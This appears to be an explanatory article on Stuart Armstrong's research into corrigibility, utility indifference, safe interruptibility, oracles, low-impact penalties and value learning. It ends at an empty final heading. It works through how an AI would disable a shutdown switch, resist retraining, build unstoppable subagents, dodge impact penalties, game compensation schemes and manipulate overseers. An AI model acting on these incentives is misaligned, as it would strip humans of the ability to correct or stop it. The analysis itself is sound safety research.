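# Stuart Armstrong on value learning, corrigibility and inferring human preferences

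## Stuart Armstrong's career and the problem he works on

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who studies how people could keep a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) correctable, and how it could work out what people want when they are muddled about it themselves. He did much of this work at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. In 2022 he co-founded the company Aligned AI.

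He came to the subject from pure mathematics. According to *Stuart Armstrong*, a short Foresight Institute profile, his Oxford doctorate was on the holonomy of projective and conformal Cartan geometries, which is very roughly the study of how a direction changes when carried around a closed loop in a curved space. He also worked in computational biochemistry, on quick ways to screen for molecules that bind to a target. The date of his move to FHI is less clear. ReligionLink, a directory of experts for journalists, dates his fellowship there from 2020 to 2022, but he already gave the institute as his address in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), and the publisher of his *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a short book for lay readers, introduced him as a Research Fellow there.

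That publisher was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. The book's proceeds went to its research, and in 2015 Armstrong and three MIRI researchers wrote a paper on AI systems that accept correction. In February 2022 he launched Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman, whom he met while she was living in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2023). The OECD's contributor page, *Stuart Armstrong*, credits him with originating "value extrapolation", the approach the company is based on. It also lists a 2023 article in which he, Gorman and two co-authors urged the European Union to address manipulative algorithms in its AI Act. Foresight Institute lists him under Aligned AI, whose social media account was still active in November 2025.

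Earlier in 2025 he and Gorman had questioned a much-discussed result from Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, who had fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on examples of insecure computer code and found that it then misbehaved on matters unrelated to code. In *Go home GPT-4o, you're drunk* (2025), Armstrong and Gorman repeated the fine-tuning and came to suspect that the model had lost its inhibitions rather than turned malevolent, because the extra training had damaged whatever keeps a chatbot polite and guarded. To test this they chose prompts that a person and a chatbot would probably answer differently. In one, a devout believer asks the model what it thinks of God; in another, the user tells it to act drunk. They collected 100 responses from the altered model and from ordinary GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o judge which ones a human had probably written. By this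 measure the altered model's answers were far more human. One of the original researchers objected that Armstrong and Gorman should have compared it with the control models, such as one fine-tuned on secure code, which they had not tested. The objection is fair, since almost any fine-tuning might make a chatbot less polite and guarded. Armstrong and Gorman also admitted that their account did not fit some of the original findings, including the misbehaviour that followed training on "evil numbers" such as 666.

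Armstrong has also worked on topics other than AI control and human values. He and Kaj Sotala collected past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that experts' dates were much like amateurs'. "Racing to the precipice", a model he built with Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes teams that skimp on safety to finish a powerful AI first. In the model, the danger can grow when the teams know more about each other's progress. His anthropic decision theory is a method for choosing well when one cannot tell which of several identical observers one is. He and Anders Sandberg calculated how few resources a civilisation would need to spread to other galaxies, which sharpened the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens.

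### What the machine was told and what its makers meant

*Smarter Than Us* opens by arguing that the machine to worry about is one that out-thinks humans, since humans run the planet by out-thinking other animals. Armstrong dismisses the killer robot of films as "nothing but an armed and armored bear". In passages quoted on Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, he argues that an AI with a superhuman level of just one of social skill, technological development or economic ability would quite likely come to dominate the world, and that an AI that reached the human level in any of them would probably not stay there long. These are large claims to rest on a few sentences, but his later work assumes only that some system becomes capable enough that its makers cannot simply overrule it.

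If that happens, the system will pursue whatever goal its makers put into it, and people are bad at putting goals into machines. Human brains evolved to understand other humans, who fill in what a speaker leaves out, and Armstrong compares learning to program with learning to talk to an alien mind. Even the best software has about one error in every ten thousand lines, but bugs are the smaller problem. Armstrong remarks in the 2013 paper that programmers often install exactly the goal they intended and later discover that it wasn't the one they wanted.

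*Value is complex and fragile*, which is not by Armstrong, gives a common illustration. A man wants his mother out of a burning building and has a device that will bring about any outcome he can specify. He asks it to maximise the distance between his mother and the centre of the building, which a nuclear weapon would do while killing her. Armstrong's own example, from a question-and-answer session about Aligned AI, is closer to how engineers train current systems. People train an AI to make humans happy, but the training data happens to fit "make more videos of happy people" better than "make people happy", so the AI can learn the wrong goal without any malfunction in training.

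In the book, Armstrong is also pessimistic about whether people could supervise an AI and step in. He expects them to hand over more and more decisions because the AI makes better ones, until humans decide only a few key matters. By then, the AI may be able to predict and manipulate the people nominally in charge. He concludes that a safe AI would have to be much more moral than a human, given the power it would hold, and that programming one seems to require solving "nearly all of moral philosophy".

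### Would a clever enough machine work out what is right?

Armstrong wrote *General purpose intelligence* to stop philosophers from assuming without argument that the problem will take care of itself. This is many people's first response, which an early draft of the paper phrases as "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality".

Armstrong starts from the orthogonality thesis of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Müller and Cannon suggest picturing a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where an agent can be at any point. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be much less intelligent will not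 stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He sets such cases aside and defends a narrower claim: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". By intelligence he means only effectiveness at reaching goals in varied situations.

The argument has three stages, each harder than the last. In theory the claim looks safe. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, collects whatever reward signal it is given about as well as any agent could, and nothing in its design favours one signal over another. AIXI would need impossible computing power, but one can imagine asking it to design a machine that shares its goal and could run in the real world. To deny that such a machine can exist, one has to believe that even a designer with unlimited resources would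 fail.

Armstrong next considers machines of human ability that people might really build. Human goals already range from the saint's to the serial killer's, and an AI modelled on a human mind could have any of them. To widen the range further, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard and cleverly at almost anything the gunman asks, and is no less intelligent for it. A single program could contain both roles, with a simple subroutine that checks progress towards some measurable goal and punishes the clever part when progress stalls. The whole program would then pursue that goal.

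For superhuman machines he relies mostly on the idea of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and does so accurately. If people can build one, they can attach it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that best serves its goal, so together they amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore hold that nobody can build such an oracle, even though every superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its own actions.

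The main objection he considers is that all superintelligent machines designed by humans might end up with the same small set of goals, whatever their designers intended. Armstrong replies that this sounds plausible when one speaks of "rational beings" and "morality", but absurd when one speaks of very efficient algorithms all performing the same task. He borrows an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The question proves less than it seems to, because a chess program knows only about chess, and the objector is thinking of a machine that understands ethics. His better reply is that designers with a goal of their own would try hard to stop their AI from drifting away from it. So would an AI that was improving itself, since an agent whose goals change is less likely to achieve its current ones. For the objection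 to hold, all of these efforts would have to fail, even those of designers and AIs that expected the drift. Armstrong also asks why their machines should all end up with the same goals if designers do miss their target.

He concedes that this works less well against a weaker objection, that some kinds of goal may be out of reach for any superintelligence humans could design. He also says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for machines people could build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the paper is ambiguous between the modest claim that clever machines with bad goals are possible and the much stronger claim that they are likely. The distinction matters because none of the three stages gives a probability. They do support the warning Armstrong draws from the thesis for AI designers, that intelligence alone does not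 guarantee good goals and somebody has to build them in.

### Utilities, rewards and policies

The thesis is easiest to see in the textbook model of a rational agent, in which the goal is a separate, replaceable part. Most of Armstrong's technical work uses this model, and the example of a commuter with an umbrella is enough to explain it.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Say the commuter gives 10 to arriving dry with her hands free, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to arriving soaked. She does not know whether it will rain, so she weighs each outcome by its probability. The result is the *expected utility* of an action:

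EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, the sum is over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and U(o) is the utility of o. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home gives an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives 8, so she takes it. The two choices have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 20%, so her *policy*, the rule for what she does in each situation, is to take the umbrella when the forecast is above 20%.

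A *reward function* is the same idea in machine learning, a rule that scores what an agent does or experiences, usually moment by moment. A step counter that gives a point for every step is an everyday example, and it has a familiar weakness, which is that the wearer can earn points by sitting and shaking a wrist.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to the reward function behind it. If the commuter takes her umbrella only when the forecast is above 20%, a neighbour can work out that she minds getting soaked five times as much as carrying the umbrella. This inference assumes that she chooses sensibly. If she is forgetful or misreads forecasts, the same behaviour is consistent with quite different preferences. Armstrong later proved with Sören Mindermann that it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right.

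The last term is *corrigibility*. An AI is corrigible if it tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Similarly, a learner driver is corrigible if she lets the instructor use the second brake pedal and has not disconnected it.

### Why a maximiser would disconnect the pedal

Suppose a gardening robot's utility is the number of tomatoes it harvests. It expects to harvest 100 if it runs until autumn and 20 if its owner switches it off in July, which it gives a 10% chance. It could disable the switch, but the work would take an afternoon and reduce the harvest by one tomato. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected harvest of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 tomatoes and disabling it gives 99, so a robot that maximises expected utility disables it.

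Nobody programmed it to value its own survival or to dislike its owner, and tomatoes have nothing to do with the result. Write p for the chance of shutdown, V_on and V_off for the utility the agent expects if it keeps running and if it does not, and c for the cost of resisting. The agent resists whenever

p × (V_on − V_off) > c

An agent can achieve more of nearly any goal while it is running, so V_on is larger than V_off, and a capable agent can often make c small. The same calculation applies to correction. If the owner plans to reprogram the robot to grow roses, the robot evaluates that plan by its present utility function, which counts only tomatoes. Agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

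Making the robot try only to secure an adequate harvest would not stop it from disabling the switch. Armstrong replied to a suggestion of this kind in an online discussion, pointing out that an agent that maximises the probability that its utility U exceeds some level u is still a maximiser, of a new utility function V that equals 1 when U is above u and 0 otherwise. If 50 tomatoes is enough, the robot succeeds 90% of the time with the switch intact and every time with the switch disabled.

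The inequality fails for an agent that has finished its task or expects its owner's intervention to produce more tomatoes. It also describes only agents that maximise something, and Armstrong acknowledges in his 2013 paper that neural networks, like humans, do not have a clear and separate utility function. The argument applies more strongly the more closely a system behaves like a maximiser. If a system does behave like one, its cooperation is poor evidence of good goals because, as Armstrong notes in the same paper, an AI skilled at cooperating would stop once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

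His research since then has addressed two questions. The first is how to control an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. His answers include *utility indifference*, which adjusts the utility function so that V_on and V_off are equal, and restricting the AI to acting as an oracle. The second is how to give an AI goals that people would endorse. This immediately raises a difficulty, which he stated in the announcement of a 2020 talk at the University of Oxford: "What are human preferences anyway?"

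Armstrong came to doubt that the question about control could be answered first and values left for later. In the same online discussions, he wrote that after long work on corrigibility, he believes nobody can build it into a machine without also giving the machine some human values. The driving lesson suggests why. The learner has to tell an instructor who is braking from a passenger whose foot has slipped, and to see that talking the instructor out of braking is no better than cutting the cable. Armstrong also suspects, though less firmly and with fewer people agreeing, that corrigibility needs so many human values that achieving it would be almost the same as solving the whole problem.

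## Making an AI indifferent to being switched off or corrected

Armstrong's first answer to the shutdown incentive leaves the AI's goal as it is and adds a reward that makes up for whatever the AI would lose by shutting down. He described it in *Utility indifference* (2010), a five-page report. It opens with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the first sign that it has turned on its makers. A very intelligent AI would deal with the explosives or the guard before misbehaving. Armstrong wanted an AI that would not bother to do this. It might still turn on its makers, but it would most likely leave the explosives armed, since a plan with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail, and the guard could then destroy it.

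Armstrong's method for creating this indifference requires the AI's makers to have access to its utility function, but they do not have to understand it. The more obvious method is to make destruction worth exactly as much to the AI as a successful revolt. The makers would then have to work out what the AI would gain from a revolt, and if they could do that, they could simply set the gain to zero.

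### A payment that cancels the loss

Let u be the AI's utility function and let X be a chance event that sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment when X either happens or fails to happen. Call the worlds where it happens E1 and the worlds where it does not E0, and write U(E1) and U(E0) for the average utility in each group, weighted by probability. Armstrong's new utility function v is the same as u in E0, and in E1 it is

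v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

The average of v over E1 is then U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0). So the AI expects the same utility whether or not X happens. The added term, −U(E1) + U(E0), is the same for every world in E1, so it does not change which of those worlds the AI prefers.

Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to the AI and destruction is worth 0. The new function, v, values destruction at 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. If X has a 99% chance, an AI that maximises u expects 0.1 and will try hard to disarm the explosives. An AI that maximises v expects 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10, and would expect 10 whatever the probability of X. If disarming the explosives takes some effort and reduces the value of carrying on to 9, the AI that maximises u still disarms them, because 9 is more than 0.1, but the AI that maximises v leaves them alone, because 9 is less than 10.

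Armstrong recommends using something like a quantum measurement for X, because the AI can't change its probability or become certain of the result in advance. Such certainty could make the formula divide zero by zero. If X is a button press instead, the AI can influence it, because people decide whether to press the button based on what they have seen, and the AI has some control over that. Armstrong also warns that an AI that rewrites itself might keep the compensation but undermine its purpose, for example by placing a higher value on revolt in worlds where X never comes up.

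In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong tries to get the benefits of a chance event while letting humans control the button. The button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random process lets it through almost every time. A compensating reward makes the AI value the signal getting through and the signal failing equally, so it loses nothing if someone presses the button. Armstrong preferred this to convincing the AI that nobody will ever press the button, because he thought it was dangerous to give a possible superintelligence a false belief. He concedes that an indifferent AI has no reason to protect the button and might take it apart if it needed the materials.

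The same paper extends the idea from shutdown to a change of goals. If the AI now maximises u and its makers want it to maximise w, its utility after the change becomes

w − E(w | the goal changes) + E(u | the goal stays the same)

Suppose the gardening robot expects to harvest 100 tomatoes, and its owner reprograms it to grow roses instead, where it expects to grow 30. Its new utility is the number of roses, minus 30, plus 100. It therefore expects 100 either way and has no reason to resist the change or hurry it along. But until the change, it works only for tomatoes and leaves no bed free for roses, even if it knows the owner is coming to reprogram it. Armstrong accepts this consequence of indifference, though he allows that it may be undesirable.

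### What goes wrong with a real button

The paper that Armstrong wrote with three MIRI researchers, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), examines how well such a payment works with a shutdown button. Armstrong is the last of its four authors, and the technique at its centre is a variation on his. The paper sets five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
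2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In the paper's model the agent takes a first action a1, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Its normal utility function is UN, and a second function, US, rewards it for shutting down properly. A fixed reward for shutdown does not work. If the reward is too low the agent resists shutdown, and if it is too high the agent may do something alarming so that people will press the button. Even a perfectly chosen reward is soon wrong, because the agent might win a lottery and suddenly have much more to lose. Soares and colleagues therefore recalculate the payment for each first action:

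f(a1) = E[UN | no press; a1] − E[US | press; a1]

The agent receives UN if nobody presses the button and US + f(a1) if somebody does. The two have the same expected value, which meets the first requirement. The agent also will not give up any normal utility just to make a press more or less likely. It chooses the same first action as a UN-maximiser that is sure nobody will press the button.

That certainty causes both failures in the paper. The agent won't give up even a little utility to make sure that its successors can be stopped. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Machinery that ignores the button gives the agent a normal utility of 10 and a shutdown utility of −100. Machinery that obeys the button takes slightly longer to program and gives the agent 9.99 and 0. If someone presses the button, the compensation raises −100 to 10 in the first case and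 0 to 9.99 in the second, so the agent builds the machinery that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues consider this the harder failure to repair, because the method is designed to compensate the agent for a bad shutdown.

The second failure is that the agent has a reason to make shutdown follow bad news. Suppose it is about to watch a coin toss, and its normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The payment gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so it builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button. It would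 also have a reason to stop people from pressing it after good news.

According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids the first failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs. Suppose the compensatory reward makes an agent behave as though the shutdown signal will always fail. The agent would accept a bet that wins 1 if the signal fails and loses 1,000 if it gets through, even though it knows that the signal almost always gets through. The claim about the first failure is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's paper of the same year, in which he admits that the agent may dismantle the button and lists unstoppable subagents among the problems that a small change might fix.

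Calculating the payment at the moment of the change, from what has actually happened by then, fixes the coin problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) define their "corrective rewards" this way in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. If the coin has already landed tails, the agent could expect only 0 from carrying on, so the payment brings it up to 0 and the arm gains it nothing. One participant in an online discussion of the shutdown problem concluded that such a payment fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals without giving it a reason to touch the switch. That seems right, but the agent still will not spend any time preparing for the other goal, so the building site problem remains.

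Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It loses a point for asking to see identification and a point whenever a human spot check, which happens 1% of the time, finds that it made a mistake. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The robot expects about 0.50 points per guest if it judges people at the door by how old they look, and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband. A corrective reward when the robot moves from the door to the bar cancels whatever it would gain from the extra wristbands, and it goes back to judging by looks. However, the robot has no reason to keep the corrective reward, because it expects neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it from its own program. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest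 making the cancellation very slightly incomplete, which would give the robot a small reason to keep the reward.

### Learning agents that do not learn from interruptions

All of this assumes an agent that plans with a known utility function, but an agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without having a concept of shutdown. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner never meant to discourage it from going out.

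Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, rather than compensating the robot for lost reward. The learning algorithm then processes the interruption as if the robot had chosen to stop. The algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, after any number of interruptions, it still ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Interruptions must also fail some of the time at first, or the robot might never explore enough to learn its task. The chance that an interruption takes effect can then rise towards 100%.

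Whether an algorithm passes depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, adds the reward it has just received to the value of the best action available in the next situation:

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This estimate is the same whether the agent next takes the best action or an interruption forces it to do something else, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Forced actions therefore lower its estimates, and it learns to avoid the places where people interrupt it.

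The paper proves this with a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. An agent can earn 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, which is worth 1.8 in total. It can also move to a second place and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2 without interruptions, but people sometimes interrupt it there and it earns 0 for that step. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, Sarsa estimates that moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays where it is permanently. A one-line change to Sarsa fixes this. When an interruption occurs, the modified algorithm updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own uninterrupted policy instead of the action it was forced to take.

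Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to do well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent is bound to resist shutdown, and it does show that intelligence alone does not produce resistance. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, so it does not cover an agent's first week or first year. The results for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can always return to any situation and try again, which is not true of an agent that can do permanent damage. Orseau and Armstrong assume throughout that the reward function is correct. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action, are as easy to make safe. An interruption the agent knows about in advance,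 such as one at 2 a.m. every night, may need a completely different solution, since people would want the agent to prepare for it.

### Oracles and low-impact AI

Armstrong has also looked for ways to limit what an AI wants to do to the world. Even an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can influence people through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only on the rare occasions when a machine erases its answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system later checks the erased answer against what happened. Since manipulating readers never earns the oracle a reward, it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the answer. In a small experiment, a neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies almost perfectly when nobody saw its forecasts. Its published forecasts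 stayed wrong, because publishing a forecast raised the company's profits. The design therefore suits questions that a machine can check later and whose answers do not depend much on people hearing them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the AI plans with. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still counts predictions that change their own outcomes among the basic problems with oracles.

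The other proposal allows the AI to act but penalises it for making a difference. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give it the utility function

U = u − μR

where u is its task, R measures its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. The task utility has an upper limit, so that no success can make up for a huge impact. To measure R, the AI compares the world as it expects it to be with a world in which it never came on. One version, which Armstrong calls "twenty billion questions", compares the probabilities of an enormous number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. The hope is that an AI cannot take over the world without disturbing some of them.

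Armstrong later found a loophole in penalties of this general kind. His main target was attainable utility preservation, a measure by Alex Turner and colleagues that penalises an action if it changes how well the agent could pursue various other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. Armstrong imagines a robot that builds a second robot, a *subagent*. The first robot programs the subagent to help or hinder it just enough that the first robot's ability to pursue those other goals appears unchanged, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing, which is never penalised, while the subagent does whatever the first robot wanted done. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, Armstrong adds that a powerful subagent would have many ways to keep the penalty very low. Twenty billion questions is less vulnerable to this trick because it counts changes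 to the world no matter which robot makes them.

In the discussion that followed, one reader concluded that a robust penalty would have to include a lot of detail about the particular environment. Turner disagreed, arguing that simple measures already worked well in complex environments and that the solution was conceptually quite simple. This does not really answer Armstrong, whose loophole is available only to an agent clever enough to design another agent.

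### From correction terms to training

Later researchers have mostly confirmed what the 2015 paper found. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, agree that indifference removes an agent's incentive to influence the instruction it receives. But they find that it gives the agent no reason to look after equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or to avoid building subagents that disobey. They describe a better version, *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent evaluates each plan as if someone from outside set the button to "pressed" or "not pressed", regardless of what the agent has done. In the coin example, the agent then gains nothing by using the arm, because setting the button from outside does not change how the coin lands. The agent also has a reason to build machinery that can stop, because it plans for the case in which the button is pressed.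 It still has no reason to keep the person at the button properly informed. Carey and Everitt knew of no algorithm that made an agent accept correction in every plausible toy example.

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the difficulty arises even for agents that do not maximise expected utility. Agents that care enough about differences between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice to get their way. Thornley also distinguishes indifference from having no preference either way. A slight improvement to one of two options makes an indifferent agent prefer that option, but it need not change anything for an agent that has no preference between them. This helps to explain why Armstrong's compensatory rewards have to be so exact.

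Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) replaces the single balanced utility function with five separate ones, ranked by priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing the task. Nayebi proves that an agent with this ranking meets the 2015 requirements in a model of the shutdown problem, and that small errors in learning the five functions create only a small chance of failure. The drawback is that the agent always waits for human approval before it acts. The low-impact function is a form of attainable utility preservation and uses the same comparison that Armstrong's subagent exploits, but an agent that puts deference first would have to ask before building a subagent.

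The companies that build today's language models try to train cooperative behaviour into the model instead of using a correction term. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model does much of the judging, using a written list of principles. Nayebi objects that both methods combine every norm into one learned score, so nothing guarantees that obeying the off switch will outweigh finishing the task when the two conflict. Such a model may well obey in practice, but its makers can find out only by testing it. Much of this training also relies on policy-search methods, and Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether safe interruptibility is easy to achieve with those methods.

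## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

If people cannot write down what they want, an AI might learn it by watching them, which is the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this cannot work unless the AI starts with some assumptions about how people fail to act on their preferences.

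A customer who orders cake every time she visits a café might like cake. She might also hate it and be so irrational that she always picks what she likes least, or she might have no preferences and order cake by reflex. All three explanations predict that she will order cake on every visit, so a waiter can't tell from her orders which is right, however many times she visits.

### Planner plus reward

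Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is whatever process, rational or not, turns R into behaviour, so it contains all the person's biases, forgetfulness and impatience. Together they produce the policy π:

p(R) = π

The AI sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann make its task as easy as possible by supposing that it already knows π perfectly, including what the customer would order in cafés she will never visit. It still has one known quantity and two unknown ones.

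Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless because it leaves the best choice unchanged. If a customer chooses cake over soup, a longer menu would show whether she likes cake or merely dislikes soup, but no menu would show whether she is rational.

The first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour. For every reward function R and every policy π, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The planner that outputs π for every reward function proves this. The customer might want to lose weight or to bankrupt the café, and have a planner that orders cake in either case.

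The second result, which builds on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, concerns what this ignorance could cost. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best achievable value and the value the policy actually achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V^π(R)

Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose a robot must serve a customer either cake or fruit, and the one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other −1. Serving the wrong one gives a regret of 2, because she gets −1 instead of 1. If the robot tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever she wants, and no other policy can guarantee less. This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that a bad outcome is likely, but nothing in the customer's behaviour rules one out.

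### Why simplicity does not help

Results like these usually lose their force once one prefers simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong at first thought that this might work here too. He and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, and found three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy π:

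- (p_π, 0): the customer wants nothing, and her planner just outputs π.
- (p_g, R_π): she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and a greedy planner picks the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational and wanted every one of her mistakes.
- (−p_g, −R_π): she gets −1 for whatever she does, and her planner picks the lowest reward. She is wrong every time.

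Suppose the shortest program for π has 1,000 lines. If a planner and a reward function fit π, applying the planner to the reward function produces π. That step takes perhaps one more line, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the program for π and a few extra lines, so all three are nearly as simple as any pair that fits can be.

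The true pair (p, R) also has a reversed version, (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Since (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, the reversed pair fits the behaviour exactly as well, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of its description. Suppose the customer actually likes cake, cares more about her health, and gives in at the counter. In the reversed pair, she dislikes cake but has a stronger desire to ruin her health, so ordering cake is one of the few decisions that serve her preferences, and an AI that believed this would help her to become ill.

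How much of this is proved depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of lines. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if turning any pair into its degenerate or reversed versions adds at most a small constant to its length. The proofs for such languages are short because the definition already includes the main step. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since picking the highest reward takes only a short loop, but nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

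Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, not a proof. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for goods. A full account of the customer's planner would have to include how strongly this affects her, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which gamble is rational after hearing an argument. Any particular account of the customer's mistakes therefore contains information about whoever is judging her, and that information is not in her behaviour.

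These arguments are plausible, but the problem raised by the reversed pair doesn't depend on them. Even if the true pair were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not make Occam's razor work either. The greedy planner seems slow because it has to run the program for π once for every available action, but a short piece of code can recognise this case and run π only once. In a note introducing Armstrong's summary of the result, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the proof suggestive but cautioned that it does not clearly apply to the techniques engineers use to keep their models simple.

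### Normative assumptions and the people who make them every day

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a person's values or mistakes. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observing behaviour. One example is "People often regret what they order on impulse." They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The parallel is a little loose, since what the customer wants is arguably a fact about her, but it becomes closer once an AI has to decide which of her wants to serve.

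People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses mostly agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn by observation. Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, suggests that people are born expecting others to pursue what they want. One reader added that people understand others by simulating them on a very similar brain, and have more trouble when the other person's mind works unusually. If so, people's success is little evidence that a machine with a very different kind of mind could do the same.

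A commenter on Armstrong's summary thought a single example could rule out absurd interpretations of what a person wants. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and chosen to make a sandwich rather than stab themselves or anyone else. Armstrong replied that ruling out one reward function provides at most one bit of information, and that a great many wrong ones remain that are simpler than the right one. He said that adding enough examples would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter answered that each example rules out whole families of reward functions, and proposed a scoring formula based on good and bad examples of behaviour. Armstrong suspected that these constraints would become trickier as the commenter made them more explicit.

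The commenter has a point, since the theorem gives no estimate of how many assumptions an AI would need. But the sandwich example works only because everyone already assumes that the commenter did not want to be stabbed. Even very natural assumptions can fail. Another participant considered the assumption that people are good at getting what they want. If human actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, an AI that relied on this assumption would conclude that people wanted that future.

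### Looking inside the brain, learning from data and reading text

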